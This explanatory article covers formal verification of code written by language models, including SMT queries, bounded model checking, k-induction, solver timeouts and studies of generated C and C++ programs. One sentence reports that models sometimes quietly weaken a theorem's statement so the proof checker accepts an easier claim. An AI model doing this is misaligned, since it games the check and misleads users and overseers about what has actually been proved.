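# Formal verification of code written by language models: how far symbolic checking scales and where timeouts matter

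## What does it mean to verify code that a language model wrote?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do, for every input it could receive. *Deductive Proof using Frama-C* (Blanchard, 2025) dates the first proof of a program to Alan Turing in 1949 and the first practical success to line 14 of the Paris metro in 1998. For decades, engineers used the method mostly in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, where a failure is serious enough to justify the experts and time it requires.

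Formal verification has a new use because language models write code faster than people can review it. Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, asked GPT-4 for a C program that reads two numbers and prints their sum. The program compiles and adds small numbers correctly. Given 2,147,483,647 and 1, it prints −2,147,483,648, because the true sum is too large for the 32-bit signed integer that C commonly uses. When they asked for a secure version, GPT-4 added a check for non-numeric input but left the overflow in place. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example still shows why proof is appealing, because a reviewer could read those few lines and see nothing wrong.

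The mathematics of verification is the same whoever wrote the program. But when a language model wrote it, nobody may have read the code closely, and the model may also have written the specification that a tool checks the code against.

### Tests and proofs

A function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer is small enough to work through completely. In the programming language Go it looks like this:

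```go
func Abs(x int32) int32 {
    if x < 0 {
        return -x
    }
    return x
}
```

The Viper Project's *Basic Specifications*, a tutorial for the Go verifier Gobra, gives three tests for a function that computes the absolute value of a 32-bit integer: −5 should give 5, 0 should give 0, and 1 should give 1. The function passes all three but is wrong for exactly one of its 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. The 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the smallest one has no positive counterpart, and negating it returns the same negative number. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that input.

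A programmer could test this function on every possible input, since a modern computer gets through four billion such calls quickly. But a function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. In general, test cases can show that bugs are present but cannot prove their absence (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025, *VerifyThisBench*). A proof covers all the inputs without running the function on any of them.

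### The example as a solver query

A proof needs a *specification*, which is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do, in a form that a tool can check. For a single function, the specification is usually a *contract* with two parts. The *precondition* must hold when another part of the program calls the function, and the *postcondition* is what the function must guarantee when it returns. The contract for `Abs` starts with the postcondition "the result is not negative" and no precondition.

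The tool then turns code and contract into a *verification condition*, a logical formula whose validity implies that the code meets the specification. One standard way is to work backwards from the postcondition. Blanchard defines the weakest precondition, WP(c, Q), as the least demanding condition on the starting state under which program c ends in a state satisfying Q. Proving the contract then comes down to proving that the stated precondition P implies WP(c, Q). An if-statement contributes one implication per branch, so for `Abs` the formula is

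(x < 0 → −x ≥ 0) ∧ (x ≥ 0 → x ≥ 0).

The right half is trivially true. Everything hangs on whether −x ≥ 0 for every negative x.

An *SMT solver* is a program that decides whether some choice of values can make a formula over numbers, arrays and similar data true. (The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories".) The verifier wants to know whether a formula holds for *all* values, so it asks the opposite question: can the function run and the postcondition fail? CppVerify's *Your first verified function*, the tutorial of a small C++ verifier, handles its own absolute-value function this way. In the input language of SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for communicating with such solvers, the query for `Abs` is short:

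```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
(define-fun result () (_ BitVec 32)
  (ite (bvslt x #x00000000) (bvneg x) x))
(assert (not (bvsge result #x00000000)))
(check-sat)
```

The second line introduces x as an arbitrary 32-bit pattern. The definition of `result` restates the function, which negates x if it is less than zero and otherwise keeps it. The `assert` line requires that the result *not* be greater than or equal to zero. The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, with x = `#x80000000`, which is −2,147,483,648. Such a value is a *counterexample*, a concrete input or execution that breaks the property.

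*FixedSizeBitVectors* (Barrett, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) defines the negation of a 32-bit pattern with unsigned value v as 2³² − v. A negative x has an unsigned value between 2³¹ and 2³² − 1, so its negation has an unsigned value between 1 and 2³¹. Values in that range below 2³¹ represent positive numbers, so the negation is negative only when its unsigned value is 2³¹, which happens only for x = −2,147,483,648.

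There are two ways to respond. A programmer can change the function, or can add a precondition that rules the input out, which here means one more line in the query:

```
(assert (not (= x #x80000000)))
```

Now the answer is "unsat". No value satisfies all the constraints together, so none of the remaining 4,294,967,295 inputs breaks the postcondition. However, every caller must now satisfy the precondition. Gobra reports an error at a call `Abs(b)` if it can establish only that b is negative, because b could still be the excluded value.

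The result also depends on how the tool models arithmetic. The query above uses bit patterns, as the hardware does. In their lectures on Microsoft's solver Z3, *Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3*, Bjørner and Nachmanson (2025) note that few verification systems do this and that most treat program variables as integers of unlimited size. For such integers, −x is positive for every negative x, so the query is unsatisfiable even without a precondition. A tool that works this way needs a separate verification condition that the negation does not overflow. Gobra finds the bug in `Abs` only with overflow checking switched on. Without that check, the proof would be valid for integers of unlimited size but not for the fixed-width integers that the program uses.

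### Why a solver may answer "unknown"

Besides "sat" and "unsat", SMT-LIB allows a solver to return "unknown", which means that the search was inconclusive. The standard predefines two reasons for this result, which are that the solver ran out of memory or that its method is incomplete for the kind of formula in the query. Many verifiers also set a time limit, and a check that reaches it without an answer is a *timeout*.

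Some of these failures are unavoidable in principle. A logic is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right yes-or-no answer for every formula in it. Whole-number arithmetic with unrestricted multiplication is undecidable, though a solver can still settle many individual formulas in it. Bjørner and Nachmanson call it "the tougher spot in verification tools".

Other failures occur because solving takes too long. A formula over 32-bit patterns has finitely many cases, so an exhaustive search would eventually find an answer. But Bjørner and Nachmanson put bit-vector logic in the complexity class NEXPTIME, where the hardest formulas can take time exponential in their length even for an idealised machine that guesses correctly at each step. Auditors of smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) work with 256-bit integers, which also have finitely many values, but far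 too many to search in practice. Even whole-number arithmetic restricted to addition and multiplication by constants is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Solvers still answer many such queries in a fraction of a second, because formulas from real programs are rarely the worst case.

When a solver fails to prove a condition, the user can't tell whether the problem is undecidable or just needs more computation, and the failure doesn't show whether the program is correct. In *Example for jessie*, a message to users of the C verifier Frama-C, Cuoq (2010) answered someone who had written an absolute-value function much like the one above. The tool had generated 14 verification conditions. Four solvers proved 13 of them and returned "unknown" on the last, and the user wondered what was wrong with the annotations. The last condition was false for the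 input −2³¹, so the code had a real bug, but a person had to supply the counterexample. Today's solvers are stronger than those of 2010, but an "unknown" still doesn't show whether a condition is true or false.

### Three families of tools

Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. No verification tool can therefore be fully automatic, exact and certain to finish on all programs. Designers must choose which of these to give up, and their choice determines how much work the user must do and how much a successful result proves. Blanchard uses the theorem to explain why the field has so many kinds of tool.

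**Bounded model checkers**, such as CBMC and ESBMC for C and Kani for Rust, search all inputs for a violation but follow each loop only up to a set number of iterations, the *unwinding bound*. The user writes a harness, a short piece of code that calls the function with arbitrary inputs, restricts them where necessary and asserts what should hold afterwards. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined 2,005 verification tasks in 24 open-source projects and found a median harness length of seven lines. Built-in checks for faults such as memory errors and arithmetic overflow need no written postcondition, which makes these tools attractive for generated code that comes without one.

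When a bounded checker reports a violation, it can show the execution that causes it. If it finds no violation, the strength of that result depends on the program's loops. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a bounded checker should then answer "true" only if every loop ends within the bound, and otherwise "unknown". *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguard, an extra check at each loop that no execution goes past the bound. If these checks pass, the result holds for every execution. `Abs` contains no loop, so a bounded checker can prove it fully.

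**Deductive verifiers**, such as Dafny, Verus, Frama-C and Gobra, work without a bound but are less automated than bounded checkers. The user writes contracts for the functions and an invariant for each loop, which is a statement that is true before the loop and after every iteration. The tool generates verification conditions and usually sends them to an SMT solver. The tool checks each function separately, relying only on the contracts of the functions it calls, so a large program breaks into many small queries. A successful proof covers all permitted inputs and any number of iterations. Blanchard points out that, in the basic theory, a program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition because it never returns, so a full guarantee also requires a proof of termination. A failed proof is harder to interpret than a failure from a bounded checker, because the code or the contract may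 be wrong, or the user may have left out an annotation that the solver needed.

**Proof assistants**, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, check a proof step by step. They can express far richer properties than an SMT solver can handle, and they don't need a solver to find the proof during the final check. But somebody has to write the proof, and until recently that took months or years of expert labour. Language models have changed this quickly. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof for one stage of a verified compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The author, who works on the compiler, set the goals and gave advice in plain language when the model got stuck, but wrote none of the proof.

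When a small checking program examines every step, people have to trust only the checker and the specification, not the model.

### Finished, accepted, right

Reports on generated code often give one figure for the share of programs "verified". That figure can conflate whether the tool finished, whether it accepted the program, and whether the specification was the right one.

Tihanyi and colleagues sort ESBMC results into four groups. The tool either completes the check and finds no violation, finds a violation and produces a counterexample, runs out of time, or stops with an error, such as a failure to parse the file. Programs in the last two groups are *undecided*. *Coverage* here means the share of all submitted programs that get a conclusive verdict, not test coverage. The *acceptance rate* is the share of attempts for which the verifier reports success.

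Suppose a model writes 100 functions (the numbers here are invented). The verifier reaches a verdict on 60 and accepts 45, so coverage is 60% and the acceptance rate is 45%. Excluding the 40 undecided functions would raise the reported acceptance rate to 75%. For 10 of the 45 accepted functions, the specification doesn't match what the user wanted, which leaves 35 that are proved to do what the user asked for.

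Published measures differ in which of these they capture. In the benchmark of Deng and colleagues, a task passes if the verification tool finishes within one minute and reports no errors. A correct program whose proof needs 70 seconds counts as a failure, just like a wrong program. The benchmark separately measures whether the specification matches the task, but the model judges this for its own output, which is weak evidence.

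Kolyakov and colleagues ran the verification tasks they had collected, and 97.2% completed within the resource limits. Maintainers had chosen to keep these tasks in their projects, and people seldom keep a check that never ends, so the figure doesn't predict how often checks of arbitrary generated programs would finish. In the same collection, 35 harnesses contained specification errors, where the written property may differ from the intended one. A tool can finish on such a harness and accept it without checking the intended property.

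Even a correct specification covers only the properties it includes. In Tihanyi and colleagues' data, a success means that ESBMC found none of the kinds of bug it checks for, such as overflows and invalid memory accesses. A program that passes can still be vulnerable to other attacks, such as SQL injection.

The absolute-value example has the same weakness. A function that always returns 0 meets the postcondition "the result is not negative" for every input, so a verifier finds no counterexample. The Viper Project's contract rules out this function by also requiring the result to equal either x or −x. Somebody has to notice if that requirement is missing, because a verifier can't detect the omission when the requirement appears only in the user's request. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that models sometimes weaken a theorem's statement to make it easier to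 prove, without flagging the change. The proof checker then accepts a valid proof of the weaker statement.

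## How does a bounded checker work, and what makes a query too hard?

One of the built-in checks of a bounded model checker is that every write lands inside its array. The following C function fails that check for some inputs:

```c
void fill(unsigned n) {
    char buf[16];
    if (n > 20) return;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = 'x';
}
```

The function writes n characters into an array of 16 cells and rejects only values of n above 20. The cells are numbered 0 to 15, so the 17th write goes to cell 16, which doesn't exist. C doesn't stop the program when this happens. In *CBMC*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) give a similar program that reads a user's name into a 16-character buffer. When they typed a name that was too long, the program printed the name followed by a password from the neighbouring memory.

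### From loop to formula

CBMC first translates the function into a control-flow graph, in which every `if` and every loop becomes a conditional jump between blocks of instructions. The loop then looks like this:

```
      i = 0
loop: if !(i < n) goto end
      assert(i < 16)
      buf[i] = 'x'
      i = i + 1
      goto loop
end:
```

CBMC added the `assert` line. It uses a quick analysis to place such checks wherever a fault looks possible, and the solver later determines which can fail. If the checks are off and the program has no assertions of its own, CBMC has nothing to prove. Kroening and colleagues show this with an absolute-value function much like `Abs`. CBMC 5.12 generated no verification conditions for it and printed "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". With overflow checking on, it generated one condition and found the overflow.

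Next, the tool unwinds the loop. For an unwinding bound of k, it replaces the loop with k nested copies of the body:

```
if (i < n) { assert(i < 16); buf[i] = 'x'; i = i + 1;
  if (i < n) { assert(i < 16); buf[i] = 'x'; i = i + 1;
    ...
```

A statement such as `i = i + 1` makes no sense as an equation, so CBMC gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns to it. The result, called *static single assignment* form, looks like i₁ = 0, i₂ = i₁ + 1, i₃ = i₂ + 1. Where two branches meet, an if-then-else term selects the value from the branch that was taken. Tihanyi and colleagues describe the same process in ESBMC, which converts the control-flow graph to single assignments and then to a formula.

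In copy number j of the loop body, i has the value j − 1. The write in that copy goes out of bounds if

n ≤ 20 ∧ j − 1 < n ∧ ¬(j − 1 < 16).

With a bound of 10, j runs from 1 to 10, so j − 1 is always below 16 and the last condition, ¬(j − 1 < 16), is false in every copy. No value of n satisfies the formula, so the checker finds no violation. With a bound of 17, the last copy gives n ≤ 20 ∧ 16 < n ∧ ¬(16 < 16), which is true for n = 17, 18, 19 and 20. The solver returns one of these values, and the checker turns it into a step-by-step trace that ends at the faulty write.

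By default, CBMC uses a SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables. CBMC therefore turns each bit of each number into a variable and each operation into a circuit, a translation called *bit-blasting*. It gives the solver these circuits as clauses, each requiring at least one of several bits or negated bits to be true. The absolute-value function produced 221 variables and 203 clauses, which the solver handled in about 4 milliseconds. In *ESBMC*, a survey of their own tool, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain that ESBMC started from the same code base as CBMC but was designed for SMT solvers, which can reason about numbers and arrays more directly.

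### The general formula

Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole (2017), in *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction for Fast Bug Detection*, give the formula behind every such check. In slightly expanded notation it is

B(k) = I(s₁) ∧ ⋁ᵢ₌₁ᵏ [ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) ∧ ¬φ(sᵢ) ].

Each s is a state, a snapshot of the program that records its current position in the code and the value of every variable. I(s₁) requires s₁ to be a permitted initial state. T(s₁, s₂) is true if one step of the program leads from s₁ to s₂. The property is φ, so ¬φ(sᵢ) means that state sᵢ violates it. The large ⋁ joins k cases with "or", one for each possible position i of the violation. For k = 3, the formula written out is

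I(s₁) ∧ [ ¬φ(s₁) ∨ (T(s₁, s₂) ∧ ¬φ(s₂)) ∨ (T(s₁, s₂) ∧ T(s₂, s₃) ∧ ¬φ(s₃)) ].

B(k) is satisfiable exactly when some execution violates the property within its first k states. Users of CBMC or ESBMC usually bound the number of loop iterations instead, because that limit is easier to choose.

The solver only has to determine whether suitable states *exist*, because the formula contains no "for all". *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) says bounded checking works well in practice because solvers are good at such formulas.

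### Telling "no bug" from "not explored"

When the bound is 10, the checker can discard executions of `fill` that need more than ten iterations. To do this, it adds an *unwinding assumption* after the last copy, which is the assumption that the loop has ended. Code after the loop then also goes unchecked for those executions. Diffblue's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, part of the CBMC manual, gives the example of a loop of 10,000 iterations followed by an assertion that always fails. With a small bound, the checker never reaches that assertion.

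An *unwinding assertion* instead reports a failure if the loop could continue past the bound. With a bound of 10, the assertion in `fill` fails, for instance when n = 20. This failure means that the search was incomplete, not that the program has a bug. According to ManKier's *cbmc*, an online copy of the tool's manual page, CBMC has inserted unwinding assertions by default since version 6.0. In earlier versions the user had to ask for them, and without them the run with a bound of 10 reports success. To interpret a count of "verified" programs from a bounded checker, a reader therefore needs to know whether these assertions were on.

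Suppose a programmer repairs `fill` by changing 20 to 16. With a bound of 17, the array check and the unwinding assertion both pass, which proves that no value of n causes an overflow. The bound has to be 17 because CBMC also counts the final loop test, which ends the loop. The necessary bound depends on the algorithm as much as on the data. Kroening and colleagues' binary search also works on a 16-cell array, but a bound of 6 is enough for a proof. They also give a locking program with a bug that the checker misses with a bound of one and finds with a bound of two. The program's loop has no useful upper limit, so they use the checker on it only to look for bugs.

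A bound large enough to turn "no violation found" into a proof is called a *completeness threshold*. If every loop ends, fully unrolling them all is enough, but this can take an impractical number of copies of the loop body. Gadelha and colleagues give the example of a loop that runs n times for an arbitrary 32-bit n, which would need about 4.3 billion copies. For programs that never end, lecture slides from TU Graz (2026) suggest raising the bound k until no execution can pass through that many states without repeating one. By then the search has covered every reachable state, though k can be very large.

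Some programs have much smaller thresholds. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs* (2023) studies loops that walk through an array. Once the array is long enough for the loop to run, its exact length often doesn't affect whether an access goes out of bounds. In those cases, checking one sufficiently long array covers all longer ones. The result helps only with programs this regular.

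### Raising the bound, and proofs without one

A user who doesn't know the right bound can let the tool search for it. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* describes a mode that starts with a bound of 0 and adds 1 after each unsuccessful round. ESBMC has a similar mode, which looks for a violation at each bound and then checks whether all loops have ended. Such a search would find nothing in `fill` up to a bound of 16 and would report the overflow at 17.

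Repeating the whole query at every bound wastes work, so ESBMC can keep what the solver derived in earlier rounds and add only the new loop copy. Dantas and colleagues report more than threefold speed-ups on programs that need deep unrolling. But the saved information takes up memory, and they warn that memory use can become prohibitive beyond an unrolling depth of about 500.

*k-induction* can prove a property without unrolling the loop to its end. ESBMC's *Verification Algorithms*, a page of the tool's documentation, describes three checks for each k. The *base case* is the ordinary bounded check B(k). If it finds no violation, the *forward condition* tests whether all loops have already ended, which would complete the proof. The *inductive step* asks whether k good states in a row can ever lead to a bad one:

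φ(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ φ(sₖ) ∧ T(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬φ(sₖ₊₁).

This formula omits the initial condition I(s₁), so s₁ can be any state, including one the program never reaches. If the formula is unsatisfiable, k consecutive good states are always followed by another good state. The base case has shown that the first k states are good, so all later ones are good too.

ESBMC applies the inductive step to a loop by giving arbitrary values to every variable that the loop body changes. In the repaired `fill`, the body changes i but not n, so n ≤ 16 still holds. The body runs only if i < n, so i < 16 whenever it runs, and one iteration is enough for the proof. The same argument would work for an array of a million cells, where full unrolling would need a million copies of the loop body.

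A small change to the code can make the inductive step fail. If the loop test is `i != n` instead of `i < n`, the repaired function behaves as before, because i starts at 0 and goes up by 1 until it reaches n. But the inductive step may now start from i = 16 and n = 5, which the program never reaches, and report an overflow that can't happen. Requiring earlier iterations to be safe doesn't help much, since the solver can start from i = 15 instead, then i = 14, and so on. Only a window of 17 iterations rules out every false start, and by then the checker has unrolled the whole loop.

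The solver lacks the fact that i never exceeds n. With that invariant as an extra assumption, one iteration is again enough. In *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants*, Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015) used a program-analysis tool to derive such inequalities automatically, and solved more verification tasks than with k-induction alone. Dantas and colleagues describe two newer sources of invariants. One is an analysis of each variable's range, which let ESBMC prove up to 7% more programs correct. The other is a language model that proposes invariants. ESBMC checks each proposal before using it, so a wrong guess wastes time but doesn't make the proof unsound.

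The inductive step is also the most expensive of the three checks, because the solver must consider states that the program can't reach. Gadelha and colleagues ran ESBMC 4.5 without a time limit on buggy programs that test whether a function's result depends on the order of an input array. Three of the programs have 59 lines each and differ in the size of the array:

| Array size | Iterations to find the bug | Time |
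|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 101 seconds |
| 40 | 41 | 847 seconds |
| 60 | 61 | 80,272 seconds (about 22 hours) |

Going from 40 to 60 cells multiplied the running time by 95. But a 20-line program whose bug appears only at iteration 1,024 took 43 minutes, so neither program length nor the necessary bound predicts running time well. Gadelha and colleagues cut the 22 hours to 159 seconds by searching from both ends. They used the inductive step to find states that lead to a violation, then checked whether the program could reach one of them. The tool version is old and the sample has only 12 programs, but the results show that a manageable query can abruptly become a timeout.

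### Following paths one at a time

*Symbolic execution* also runs a program on arbitrary inputs and uses a solver to find concrete values, but in its basic form it follows each path through the program separately. If a loop runs 10 times and its body contains one `if` that can go either way each time, the program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. With 20 iterations, it has more than a million. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) names loops and function calls as the main sources of this *path explosion*. According to *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), KLEE, a well-known symbolic execution tool, can't treat a second pass through a loop as a repeat of the first because each pass adds its own conditions on the inputs. The paper's example loop produces around 2¹⁰⁰ states.

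CBMC normally merges the two sides of a branch where they meet and builds one formula for the whole program instead of listing the paths, according to *Folder goto-symex*, Khazem and Brain's notes for the tool's developers. Ten passes through the `if` then add ten groups of if-then-else terms instead of 1,024 separate paths. But the solver still has to deal with the combinations. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) explains that merging reduces the number of paths but makes the constraints more complex, and gives an example of a loop with m states for which the merged formula grows at least with the square of m. CBMC can also explore one path at a time if the user prefers many small queries to one large one.

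### What makes the formula hard

Nested loops multiply the copies. Rocha and colleagues apply one bound to all loops, so a bound of 20 produces 400 copies of the innermost body when two loops are nested and 8,000 when three are. Each copy adds new variables and checks. CBMC users can set a separate bound for each loop, which avoids many copies when the inner loop runs only a few times. According to *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), users can also limit recursion depth and the size of data structures, but every such limit leaves some larger inputs unchecked.

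Pointers add cases to the formula because the checker may be unable to determine which variable or memory block `p` refers to when a program reads `*p`. CBMC replaces the read with a chain of the form "if p points to a, use a; otherwise, if p points to b, use b", which grows with the number of candidates. ESBMC's *Memory Model and Pointer Safety* explains that ESBMC represents each pointer as an object and an offset into it. An access is in bounds if the offset lies within the object's size. Each call to `malloc`, C's function for requesting memory, creates a new object, and the formula must record whether the program has freed it. By default, the formula also covers failed requests. A large part of a typical formula therefore tracks memory.

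Multiplication produces large circuits. An adder needs a number of gates roughly proportional to the width of its inputs, but schoolbook multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, which takes 1,024 one-bit products for 32-bit integers and 65,536 for the 256-bit integers used in smart contracts. *An Incremental Abstraction Scheme for Solving Hard SMT-Instances over Bit-Vectors* (2020) notes that division and remainder also have large encodings.

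Multiplication can be hard to reason about even when the circuit is small. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2017) cites a 2016 assessment that no known technique could prove a × b = b × a beyond 16 bits once the problem was in clause form. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) reports that solver performance still collapses on formulas that require substantial reasoning about multiplication. The major solvers avoid the commutativity problem by rewriting products into a standard order before bit-blasting, so the SAT solver never has to prove that a × b equals b × a. This step may not help with a program that depends on a less obvious property of multiplication.

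A solver can also replace the multiplication with a looser condition that allows more results than the real operation. If the looser formula has no solution, the exact one has none either, and the solver doesn't need the full circuit. If the looser formula has a solution, the solver must try a more precise version, and in the worst case it ends up using the exact multiplication.

Arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values, requires circuits that align exponents and round results. According to Dantas and colleagues, adding two 64-bit floating-point numbers produces thousands of clauses after bit-blasting. The entire absolute-value check produced 203. Some SMT solvers have built-in rules for floating-point arithmetic, and ESBMC uses these where it can because the resulting formulas are smaller and are solved faster.

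Library functions are a problem when the checker doesn't have their source code. CBMC and ESBMC include models of common C functions, which are simplified or rewritten versions that the tool can analyse. A detailed model adds its own branches and loops to the formula. Without a model, a checker can treat the result of a call as an arbitrary value. This keeps the formula small but allows impossible results, such as −1 for the square root of 4, which can cause false alarms. Kroening and colleagues compared 22 versions of CBMC on the same benchmarks and found that later 5.x versions solved many more floating-point programs than earlier ones. They attribute the improvement to a more complete model of C's mathematics library, added in version 5.8.

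## What do bounded checkers find in generated programs?

Since 2023, several groups have run ESBMC's built-in checks on generated programs, sometimes on hundreds of thousands of them. In the largest collection, ESBMC reported a violation in 62% of the programs. That figure is a poor guide to how often the programs would fail in use, because ESBMC reached no verdict on about 30% of them and some of the reported violations depend on inputs or failures that a user may never encounter.

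### Two versions of FormAI

Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, used GPT-3.5-turbo to write 112,000 C programs in one day for about $200. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "relaxed" or "mathematical", and asked for at least 50 lines. They kept only programs that compiled. They then ran ESBMC, a bounded model checker, on each one for up to 30 seconds, checking only a single iteration of each loop.

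ESBMC processed 106,139 of the programs. The other 5% either failed to compile with ESBMC's compiler or crashed the tool. ESBMC found violations in 57,389 programs, which is 51.2% of the collection and 54% of those it processed. Tihanyi and colleagues report a single total for the other processed programs, so it is unknown how many passed and how many timed out.

A search bounded to one loop iteration also misses many bugs. It would miss the one in `fill`, the function from the previous section, which goes wrong only on its 17th write. Tihanyi and colleagues explain in their 2024 study that programs with bugs in later iterations had counted as successes, which gave a false impression of safety.

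Version 2 of FormAI therefore replaced the fixed bound with k-induction. ESBMC had 500 seconds per program, on a machine with 192 processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory. Version 2 also added programs from eight more models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Falcon-180B. Removing near-duplicates left 310,531 programs. ESBMC found violations in 62.07% of these and proved 8.27% free of the faults it checks for. It timed out on 26.99% and ended in an error on 2.67%.

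GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in both versions, and its violation rate rose from 51.2% to 65.1%. The deeper search probably explains most of the rise, although the programs also differ somewhat because version 2 leaves out those shorter than 50 lines. All nine models are long out of date, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

Two kinds of fault account for two thirds of the 765,366 violations in version 2. The more common one, at 37.8%, is the use of a null pointer, an address that marks the absence of data. `malloc` returns a null pointer when a request for memory fails, and ESBMC checks that case. It therefore reports a violation when a program uses new memory without checking for failure, even though a small request rarely fails on an ordinary computer. The missing check is a real defect, but its importance depends on where the program runs.

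The other common fault, at 28.0%, is a buffer overflow in `scanf`, the C function that reads typed input. If a program uses `scanf` to read text without a length limit, a user who types too much overwrites neighbouring memory, which is a classic security hole. But Tihanyi and colleagues also count two such overflows in the GPT-4 program that adds two numbers. That program reads its input with `%d`, which stores a single integer however much the user types. A number that is too large is still an error in C, but it doesn't overwrite other memory. The published counts don't separate these reads from the ones that can overwrite memory.

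### Generated and human code on the same tasks

FormAI contains no human-written programs, so we can't tell from it whether its violation rates are unusual. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares human and generated code using VulBench-CPP, a collection of 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-competition tasks. Three models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of the programs, and the other 1,695 are accepted human solutions. The models are newer than those in FormAI but far behind the best models of 2026, and the study makes no claim about frontier models.

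Mahmud and colleagues ran ESBMC for up to 60 seconds per program, with an unwinding bound of 10 and unwinding assertions turned off. A success therefore means only that ESBMC found no violation within ten iterations of each loop.

| Result | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 2,058 | 23.1% |
| No violation within the bound | 1,501 | 16.8% |
| Timeout | 3,036 | 34.0% |
| Parse error | 2,315 | 26.0% |
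| Other error | 8 | 0.1% |

Coverage is thus 39.9%, and at first it was only 21.7%. In the first run, ESBMC could not parse 5,039 of the programs, and a single line caused two thirds of these failures:

```cpp
#include <bits/stdc++.h>
```

The line `#include <bits/stdc++.h>` loads the entire C++ standard library, which saves typing in a competition, but the header conflicts with ESBMC's own models of the library. The line appears in 84.1% of the human programs, 58.8% of Qwen's, 19.0% of Llama's and none of Gemma's. As a result, ESBMC initially decided only 7.1% of the human programs but 33.3% of Gemma's. Mahmud and colleagues then replaced the header and made two other edits that leave the programs' behaviour unchanged. After these edits, ESBMC decided 58.9% of the human programs and still 33.3% of Gemma's. The human programs went from the lowest share decided of any group to the highest,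 with no change in the quality of the code.

Among the programs on which ESBMC reached a verdict, it found violations in 60.1% of the human solutions and 56.9% of the generated ones. Using a statistical model that accounts for several solutions sharing a task, Mahmud and colleagues estimated that the odds of a violation were 25% lower for generated code (95% confidence interval 8% to 39% lower).

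Their runtime tests gave the opposite result. They compiled the programs with *sanitizers*, which add checks that report faults such as overflows and invalid memory accesses while the program runs, and ran them on the competitions' public test inputs. The sanitizers reported faults in 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human-written ones. After adjustment for how many tests each program passed, generated code had about twice the odds of a fault (odds ratio 2.15, 95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03).

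The sanitizer result is better evidence about failures in use, because each report comes from running the program on an input that the task allows. But it doesn't show that correct generated programs are riskier than correct human ones. Only 19% of the generated programs that ran a test passed all of them, compared with 75% of the human programs. Among the programs that passed every test, the sanitizers found faults in 14 of 764 generated programs and 27 of 748 human ones. The generated programs that passed are a small, selected group, perhaps from the easier tasks, so their lower fault rate is also weak evidence about correct programs.

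### Violations on excluded inputs

Many of the violations that ESBMC reports in VulBench-CPP may have no practical effect, because ESBMC allows any value for each number a program reads. Competition tasks state limits on their input, and solutions don't have to check them. Arithmetic overflow, which often requires extreme values, accounts for 1,261 of the 2,058 programs with violations.

Mahmud and colleagues give an example of a program written by Gemma. It reads a number n, creates a C++ vector of n elements, fills it with values and then runs a loop with the test `d < n - 1`. ESBMC reports that `n - 1` overflows when n is −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit integer. The task excludes this input, and the overflow may also be impossible in a real run. Standard C++ treats a negative vector size as an enormous positive one and throws an exception, so the program would stop before the subtraction.

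Such cases seem to be common. ESBMC reported violations in 60% of the human solutions it could decide, although all the human solutions had passed the competitions' own judging. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that a high violation rate is weak evidence of risks specific to AI.

Arbitrary inputs are a reasonable assumption for other kinds of program. FormAI's programs often read from a keyboard, where a user can type any number, and a program that receives data from the internet must handle whatever an attacker sends. In these programs, an overflow on an extreme value is a real bug. The same counterexample can be serious in one program and irrelevant in another, and a count of violations doesn't distinguish the two cases.

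A precondition can rule out irrelevant inputs if it is correct. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a language-model agent translated programs into C for checking with CBMC, which produced 72 counterexamples. Of these, 65 (about 90%) were correct, and they exposed 63% of the 103 programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The other seven were false, mainly because of wrong preconditions.

### Programs that passed and then failed

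The sanitizer runs also show what ESBMC missed. Of the 8,918 programs in VulBench-CPP, 4,962 compiled and had at least one public test, and the sanitizers reported faults in 657 of these. ESBMC's results for the same 657 programs were:

| ESBMC result | Programs with a sanitizer fault |
|---|---|
| Violation | 120 |
| No violation within the bound | 99 |
| Timeout | 290 |
| Parse error | 145 |
| Other error | 3 |

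ESBMC flagged 18% of the programs that failed at run time, though the fault it reported was not necessarily the one that caused the failure. It reached no verdict on two thirds of these programs. Of the 219 it did decide, it passed 99, or 45%.

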